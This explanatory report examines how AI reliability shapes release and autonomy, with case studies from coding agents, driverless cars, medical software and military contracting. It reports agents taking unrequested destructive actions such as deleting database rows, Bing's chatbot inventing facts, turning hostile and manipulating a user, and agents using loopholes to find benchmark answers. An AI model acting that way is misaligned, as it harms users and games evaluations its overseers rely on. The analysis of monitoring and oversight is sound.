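Anthropic ran the automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their judgement to it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Unlike the testers, the check performed equally well however long the session was.

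Evidence from real work is weaker but consistent. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and a model graded them. Users also chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

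Anthropic justified the agent's extra autonomy by citing better checks on it, not greater reliability. Reliability research can therefore lead to more autonomy by improving the checks on an agent as well as the agent itself.

The change of default gave less control to users who had carefully read every prompt, but it better protected those who had bypassed all checks and then accepted the offer to switch to auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

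### Does better AI make people less attentive?

If people pay less attention as AI improves, they may miss more of the errors that remain. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to explain why paying less attention could be rational. A recruiter can follow an AI's recommendation about a job candidate or make the effort to check it, which always gives the right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of checking reduces that by 0.1. If the AI has a 12% chance of being wrong, following it is worth 0.88 and checking is worth 0.90, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the AI's chance of error falls to 8%, following it is worth 0.92, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 8% of the time.

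As in the model by Huang and colleagues, a small improvement in the AI can make the overall result worse because people put less effort into checking it. Further improvement eventually makes up for this, since a perfect AI needs no checking.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to judge 44 job applications. They had to decide whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

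He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. He also told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI's help, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the final 32 applications, without the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI help are adjusted for differences between the groups:

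| AI help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, and followed its recommendations more often. They were one percentage point less accurate despite having better advice, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also took account of how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

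Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 50% longer. The title suggests that good AI makes people inattentive, but the experiment may instead show that unreliable AI makes them more careful than usual.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same numbers that a company with a task like this should take the recruiters out of it rather than try to keep them attentive. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations, but they changed enough of them to lower the figure to 74%. By Collins's standard, the AI had too little autonomy, because the human check took time and made the decisions worse.

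Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters saw descriptions of the two imperfect AIs that differed in wording as well as in accuracy figures. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". Any of these differences could have caused the change in behaviour. Collins is more confident about the effect on time and effort, for which the statistical evidence is much stronger.

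Later evidence supports the general worry that people overseeing AI miss its errors, but not Dell'Acqua's specific claim that they pay less attention when the AI is more reliable. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Huang and colleagues analysed one clinician's X-ray readings and found that the clinician worked faster with AI and appeared to catch few of its errors. Neither study compared a better AI with a worse one, so these results can't show that reliability itself reduces attention.

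The recruiters overruled an AI that was better than they were, while the testers approved commands they should have stopped. One possible reason for the difference is that recruiters must make a decision about every candidate anyway, whereas programmers see an approval prompt as an interruption to another task. If so, how much people defer to an AI depends on the design of their work as well as on the AI's reliability.

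### Finding out about failures

People can adjust autonomy to reliability only if they learn when an agent fails, and many organisations have no good way to measure this. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring of the agent in use. In the survey, only 39% of deployed agents had been compared with the people or software that did the job before. A team without these measurements can't tell whether its agent succeeds 85% or 95% of the time, although in the $100 invoice example the company should review the agent's work at 85% and not at 95%.

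Some failures also take longer to discover than others. A coding agent's program usually passes or fails its tests within minutes. The agent that prepares insurance requests may look successful until an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's treatment is late. When feedback is slower, a team needs longer to gather evidence for loosening its controls, and an overconfident team can do more harm before it tightens them. Anthropic makes a similar point, suggesting that trust in agents could grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in software because checking the work takes more effort.

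Software made up almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so much of what we know about autonomy comes from the field where failures are easiest to see. Even in software, tests check only whether the finished program works. If the agent deletes a colleague's branch while writing it, the tests will usually still pass, and the programmer may not find out until the colleague looks for the branch.

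## What happens where a regulator or customer sets the bar?

In driving and medicine, a government agency often decides whether an AI system is reliable enough, because a driverless car can injure people who never agreed to rely on it and a patient can rarely tell whether a diagnosis is right. A programmer who trusts a coding agent too much, by contrast, mostly puts their own work at risk. For weapons, the customer is a government with its own rules. General-purpose models don't have to pass a comparable reliability test before they go on sale, although governments occasionally intervene for other reasons, as the US did with its export-control order in June.

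### Cars that still need a driver

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the usual scale of driving automation:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when asked |
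| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels measure autonomy, not reliability. A bad Level 4 car could crash more often than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system without first showing a regulator how well it drives. Federal regulators can investigate later and seek a recall. California doesn't require an autonomous vehicle permit for Level 2 systems, because a person is still the driver.

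Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. It can handle most of a journey, but the owner has to keep watching and is responsible for what the car does. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Both numbers can rise simply because people use the systems more, and federal reports include crashes that other drivers caused. But if regulators had required proof of reliability before sale, these crashes would at least have raised the question of whether Tesla should keep selling the system.

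Tesla claims that cars using FSD have one-ninth as many major collisions per mile as human drivers. It counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. It compares miles driven per major collision with an estimate for US drivers. The comparison favors FSD to some extent, because Teslas are newer than the average car and owners choose when to switch the system on.

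Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, disputes the company's figures in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and finds that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. From January to September, airbag crashes rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 off the highway, and 160% to 536 on highways. City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. City streets are harder to drive, so some of the decline in safety could come from where people use FSD rather than from worse software.

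Neither side's figures show how well FSD would drive alone. If the software would cause ten crashes per million miles and an attentive driver prevented nine of them, the record would show only one. A good record with supervision is a reason to keep selling the supervised product, but only weak evidence that the software would be safe without a driver.

### Permission to remove the driver

California requires much more evidence for a car with nobody behind the wheel. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to the DMV for permission to deploy. The company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must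 also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers, as CPUC (2026) explains in its letter approving an expansion by Waymo, which Google's parent company owns. The approval covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. It came in August, and the DMV had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell, 2026).

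Few companies have received permits to operate vehicles without a driver in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June, but only six had ever received a permit to test without a driver, and only three had received a permit to deploy without a driver. Some of the others may have run out of money or interest rather than failed to meet the standard.

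The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Waymo estimates that people driving in the areas it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its car has no more of them than people do. It would need about 14 million miles to show the same for serious injuries. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case.

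### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for a proper comparison with human drivers. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates human drivers' crash rate from police records and traffic data for the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead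 of 82%.

The figure for serious crashes is less precise. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. If three is the true count, the real reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance variation. Even an 85% reduction would be far better than human drivers. Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, but other researchers can check its list of crashes against the federal data.

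Crash rates also leave out other failures. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Human drivers also struggle when traffic lights fail, but they don't all get stuck for the same reason at the same time. The new rules require companies to report stranded cars and to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

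### Losing permission

Despite Waymo's safety record, the California DMV banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the agency considered them an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the first incident caused no collisions or injuries, but it had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen similar incursions to federal regulators.

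Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict the company's figures. A system can be much safer than people on average and still have a dangerous weakness in one setting.

Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and it tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. For the DMV to lift the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has therefore limited the autonomy of a service already on the market. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

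Until this year the DMV could not have done this so easily, because its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily instead of taking away its permit.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without drivers, amid claims that the company had stopped its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got that permission back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Both the car's unreliability and the regulator's doubts about Cruise's honesty helped end the release.

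Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Small rounding errors had made the software shut itself off. The DMV let the company return to the road about a year later, but only with safety drivers. This was a setback for Pony.ai, which was still testing, but needing safety drivers removed the reason for Cruise's service, because its business was selling rides without paying drivers.

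The DMV can now limit where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it runs. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate to do so. The new powers make it easier to act early, and what might have been a decision about release becomes one about how much autonomy to allow.

### Tesla without a driver

Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas, where companies get permission mainly by certifying that their vehicles meet the state's conditions. Texas doesn't require the testing miles that California does. In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

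A distance of 380,000 miles is too short to show much. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in Austin, people would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29% of the time. Tesla also decided which incidents were notable.

In September, Tesla launched a driverless service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car it designed for the purpose. The news site Electrek counted eight crashes in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board. The total of eight is therefore a poor measure of the taxi service's safety, and it can't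 be converted into a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

Californians can buy Tesla's supervised system, but in June Waymo was the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state. Tesla may have chosen Texas for driverless rides partly because its headquarters are there. Still, Tesla sells its driving technology across the country for use with a driver, and carries passengers without one only where a state allows it.

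### Medical software that advises or decides

In US medicine, human supervision can exempt software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to a clinician is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. The most important is that the clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it. A program that suggests possible causes of a patient's symptoms and shows its reasoning may therefore need no FDA approval.

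The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of them for radiology, but the great majority leave the decision to a clinician. The developer of a program that marks possible tumours on scans may have to show that doctors read scans better with it than without it. The software can miss some tumours as long as the doctor finds them. That requires the doctor to keep looking carefully, but people often become less attentive when they check a machine's work.

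In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

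To test the system, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, 2018). Clinic staff took the photographs for the software after a short training course. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent centre graded them without seeing the software's results. The trial therefore measured the whole procedure as clinics would use it, including any mistakes staff made with the camera.

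For the 819 people with complete results, the software's answers compared with the specialists' as follows:

| Specialists' grading | Software refers patient | Software does not refer patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild disease or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. After adjusting for having recruited extra high-risk patients, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both beat the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

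The system works alone and missed about one case in eight, but the stakes are much lower than for, say, software that decides whether someone in an emergency department is having a heart attack. The disease usually progresses slowly, a patient whom the system misses should have another test in a year, and a false alarm leads to an examination by a specialist. For many patients, the realistic alternative was no examination at all.

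The FDA's standard decided whether IDx-DR went on sale. The developer of an advisory product can offer to keep the doctor in charge, but IDx-DR was meant to test people at clinics that had no specialist. The FDA could in principle have required a specialist to check every image, but that would have removed most of the reason to buy the system.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah is reducing doctors' supervision of an AI prescription system in stages. In January 2026, it allowed a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The programme covers people who already take a drug for a chronic condition, and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before they reach a pharmacy. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's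 prior approval.

State and federal laws don't ordinarily let AI prescribe. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Companies could already offer software that prepared a renewal for a doctor to sign. Utah therefore had to decide only whether Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions without a doctor's signature, not whether the company could operate at all.

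Doctronic supported its application with 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. That is encouraging, but treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. Agreement with doctors also doesn't guarantee that a plan was correct.

Counting each drug class separately is sensible, since a system that handles blood-pressure drugs well might be worse with antidepressants. But 250 cases can only rule out fairly common errors. Even if doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing. In the invoice example where an error costs $10,000, the company should stop reviewing only when the agent makes fewer than one error in about 1,600 invoices. Showing that a renewal system meets the same standard would take about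 4,800 renewals without an error.

Whether 250 is enough depends on how much harm a bad renewal does. Most patients have already taken the drug safely, and running out can also be dangerous. But a kidney problem or a new prescription from another doctor can make a familiar drug harmful, and the patient may not mention either. Such cases are rare enough that 250 renewals might include none.

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the programme halted. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the state as letting algorithms handle routine renewals to ease a severe shortage of clinicians. The board's objection shows that official bodies in the same state can disagree about the standard. The most useful evidence would compare how often patients are harmed after an automated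 renewal with how often similar patients are harmed after a doctor renews the drug. A high rate of agreement with doctors during the first 250 renewals would not show this.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed about how much the military could do with Claude, which it was already using. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

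Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but not to weapons that keep a person in control. Unlike its objection to surveillance, this objection was partly about reliability. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work with it to make them more reliable.

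The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It mainly objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Elected governments and commanders answer for those decisions, and a commander needs to know in advance that software will work. The department also had its own standard, Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

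That directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so the disagreement had practical consequences. A person can take too long to approve each shot when missiles are approaching a ship, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. In the terms of the invoice example, review can be very burdensome in war, but an unreviewed error can also do enormous harm, because a mistaken attack can kill civilians or the military's own soldiers. Anthropic was in effect arguing that no current model had reached the autonomy threshold, while the department was arguing that it should make that judgement itself.

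On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards and involve security-cleared staff.

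OpenAI said its terms were stronger than Anthropic's and fixed the relevant rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to the rules could not weaken the terms. But its clause on weapons applies only where the existing rules require human control, whereas Anthropic had wanted a ban that applied even where they did not. Running models only in the cloud may matter more in practice, because a weapon that has to work without a connection can't rely on a model in a distant data centre.

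Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government in one of two related cases. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, leaving Anthropic excluded from military contracts, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), and Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

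The appeals court's majority found enough evidence for the department to conclude that Claude's restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. Here "unreliable" means that Claude might refuse an order, whereas Amodei had meant that a model might attack the wrong target. Making a model more accurate would help only with Amodei's concern. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

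### Does supervision explain where the bar falls?

If people can legally supervise a system, reliability standards should mostly affect its autonomy. If autonomy is what the customer is buying, the same standards should decide whether it reaches the market. The cases mostly fit, but it also matters whether supervision is worth paying for:

| System | Is a supervised version legal? | Is it worth having? | What the standard decided |
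|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driver assistance | Yes | Yes | Autonomy: the driver must keep watching |
| Driverless taxis | Yes, with a safety driver | Only for testing | Release, and later autonomy in particular settings |
| IDx-DR | Yes | Hardly, at clinics with no specialist | Release |
| Utah's prescription renewals | Yes | Yes | Autonomy |
| Claude in the military | Yes | Yes | Autonomy, until the dispute ended its adoption |

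A regulator who requires a safety driver keeps robotaxis off the market, even though the cars can still legally use the road. A safety driver costs about as much as an ordinary taxi driver, so a supervised robotaxi saves its owner almost nothing. Similarly, in the invoice example, reviewed use is never the cheapest choice when a review costs as much as doing the job by hand.

Waymo's freeway ban shows that once a product sold for its autonomy is on sale, regulators don't have to choose between allowing it everywhere and banning it entirely. A robotaxi may be reliable enough for some roads but not others, and the DMV now has the power to restrict it to those roads. Such restrictions work only if the restricted product is still worth selling. A robotaxi that can't use freeways still carries passengers, though more slowly on some journeys. IDx-DR would do little more than take images if it weren't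 allowed to diagnose.

The military case fits least well. The disagreement was about autonomy, as expected for a system that people can supervise, but Anthropic lost the customer altogether. No failure by Claude caused this, and a better test score would probably not have prevented it. The department rejected a supplier that wanted to limit autonomy, so a developer that is cautious about unsupervised use can also lose sales of the supervised product.

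## Which kinds of reliability research change release, and which change autonomy?

Regulators and customers can set a standard, but researchers have to get a system to meet it, usually by working on one fault at a time. They might train an agent to make fewer mistakes, teach it to ask before it deletes a file, or build a way to undo the deletion. These kinds of work can affect release and autonomy differently. The best-argued historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

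### The dispute over human feedback

In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The main alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to copy examples of good answers.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people who worried about AI safety thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable, which would speed up progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano replied that imitation worked nearly as well, that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, and that other developers would have adopted it eventually. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

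Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched two months earlier, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano's evidence included two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002, which was trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen suggested that 003 was only modestly better. Other commenters disagreed about how ChatGPT compared with these models. One had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003.

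OpenAI had trained 002 partly on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so both models had learned from people's ratings. A modest difference between them could therefore understate how much those ratings had improved GPT-3. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

Christiano thought the chat interface mattered more than RLHF. Anyone could talk to ChatGPT on a website, whereas OpenAI had designed its earlier service for developers. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT surprised them. Christiano expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 anyway. Habryka replied that RLHF gave developers finer control, particularly over controversial answers,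 which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement about ChatGPT's effect on investment. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano said he would probably accept that as the effect. Christiano estimated that human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both were guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

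OpenAI was selling developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, before it applied RLHF to the model, so RLHF wasn't necessary for that first release. But developers could test GPT-3 and build their own filters around it, which the public could not easily do. RLHF may therefore have mattered more to the later decision to offer a chatbot to everyone. If Habryka was right about controversial answers, RLHF helped to widen the release, but if Christiano was right, OpenAI could have launched a similar chatbot without it. The difference between 002 and 003 doesn't show who was right, because OpenAI sold both. The extra investment would bring forward the release of later models, not of ChatGPT itself.

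### Bing's conversation limits

In February 2023, a few weeks after Christiano's post, Microsoft launched a preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot invented facts, became hostile and, in one widely read transcript, tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse.

Habryka took this as evidence for his side. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Bing's chatbot without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not. Bing could also read web pages, and users were deliberately planting text for it to find. We therefore can't tell from this case how well a carefully trained chatbot would have done without RLHF.

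A commenter in the same discussion guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but prevents many more of its bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely by how well they can prevent the bad ones. If so, both sides could be right, because RLHF could barely change average quality and still affect release.

Microsoft kept the chatbot available but limited conversations, at first to five replies per session. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as an implicit admission that the system became less reliable as conversations went on. The limit is closest to a restriction on autonomy because, like the ten-step limits many companies set for their agents, it reduced how long the system could run before a fresh start. This prevented the long conversations where the worst behaviour occurred.

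Bing is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes keep a badly behaved system available and restrict its use. Microsoft had a strong reason to do this because it was competing with Google at the time. Restricting Bing was also workable, because a strange reply from a search engine usually does little damage and short conversations were still useful.

### Measuring reliability separately from capability

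ChatGPT was also more capable than the original GPT-3, which makes it hard to say what its reliability contributed. The study by Rabanser and colleagues tries to measure reliability separately. Its final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides the four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How the researchers tested it |
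|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail, when data formats change and when the request is reworded | Caused faults with a probability of 20%, changed formats and wrote five versions of each request |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
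| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are | Had another model examine the record of each task |

GAIA, one of the two test sets, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, use files and reason over several steps. The smaller set, from τ-bench, requires an agent to deal with simulated airline customers and change their bookings.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own dashboard, shows average accuracy ranging from 16.7% for the worst agent to 80.0% for the best, but overall reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability score leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters.

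Reliability scores span a narrower range partly because even the least reliable agent scored 0.69, which left less room for improvement. The best accuracy score closes 76% of the gap between the worst score and a perfect one, and the best reliability score closes 58%. By this measure reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

However, part of the reliability score rises automatically with accuracy. Its predictability component is the combined confidence score, which equals accuracy for an agent that always claims to be certain. That component accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the most and least reliable agents. The two agents' scores were much closer on consistency (0.82 and 0.72) and robustness (0.94 and 0.92). These narrower gaps support the researchers' finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

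Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.84 on one set of tasks and 0.61 on the other, according to its *Agent* page from Princeton. A company could therefore reasonably give the same model much more autonomy for one kind of work than for another.

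The final version corrects an error in the February 2026 preprint, which gave a consistency score of zero to any task that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now scores 0.36 instead of zero, so the preprint's figures understate how consistent agents were. The researchers also closed several loopholes that had let agents find the answers to GAIA questions, for example in online copies of the test.

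### What each kind of work is likely to change

The classification below is an inference from the two thresholds in the invoice example and the cases of withheld and regulated systems. The size of each effect is unknown.

| Kind of work | Likely effect on autonomy | When it could affect release |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average success | More, once the agent passes the autonomy threshold | When no supervised version is worth selling |
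| Consistency | More, on tasks the agent is known to do well | When customers must all get the same treatment |
| Knowing when to stop and ask | More on some tasks, less on others | When the system can pass hard cases to a person |
| Staying within scope and reporting truthfully | Mixed, because review becomes more useful as well as less necessary | For most agents, since supervision depends on it |
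| Limiting the damage of errors | More, even if the agent makes as many errors | When the possible damage is what keeps the product off the market |
| Machine-checked proof of software | More, for the properties proved | Perhaps when a developer is holding back a model that is good at hacking |

### Success rates and consistency

A higher success rate can make an agent reliable enough to release, or to work with more autonomy, depending on the stakes. But it won't necessarily change when a general-purpose model is released, because the developer can already sell the model for low-stakes work.

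Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. The autonomy threshold in the $10,000 example, about 99.94%, falls within that range. They also expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If they are right, research on average success may make supervised agents more useful for a long time before it justifies letting them do high-stakes work unsupervised.

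Making an agent robust to changed conditions has similar effects, because it raises the success rate in ordinary use. Most agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A company that tests an agent only with requests written by its own staff may therefore overestimate how well the agent will do with customers.

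Consistency is useful mainly because it lets people learn where an agent succeeds, but it isn't enough by itself. The least accurate agent in the study got 16.7% of tasks right but scored 0.80 for giving the same outcome each time, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks. An agent with 71.1% accuracy scored lower, at 0.71.

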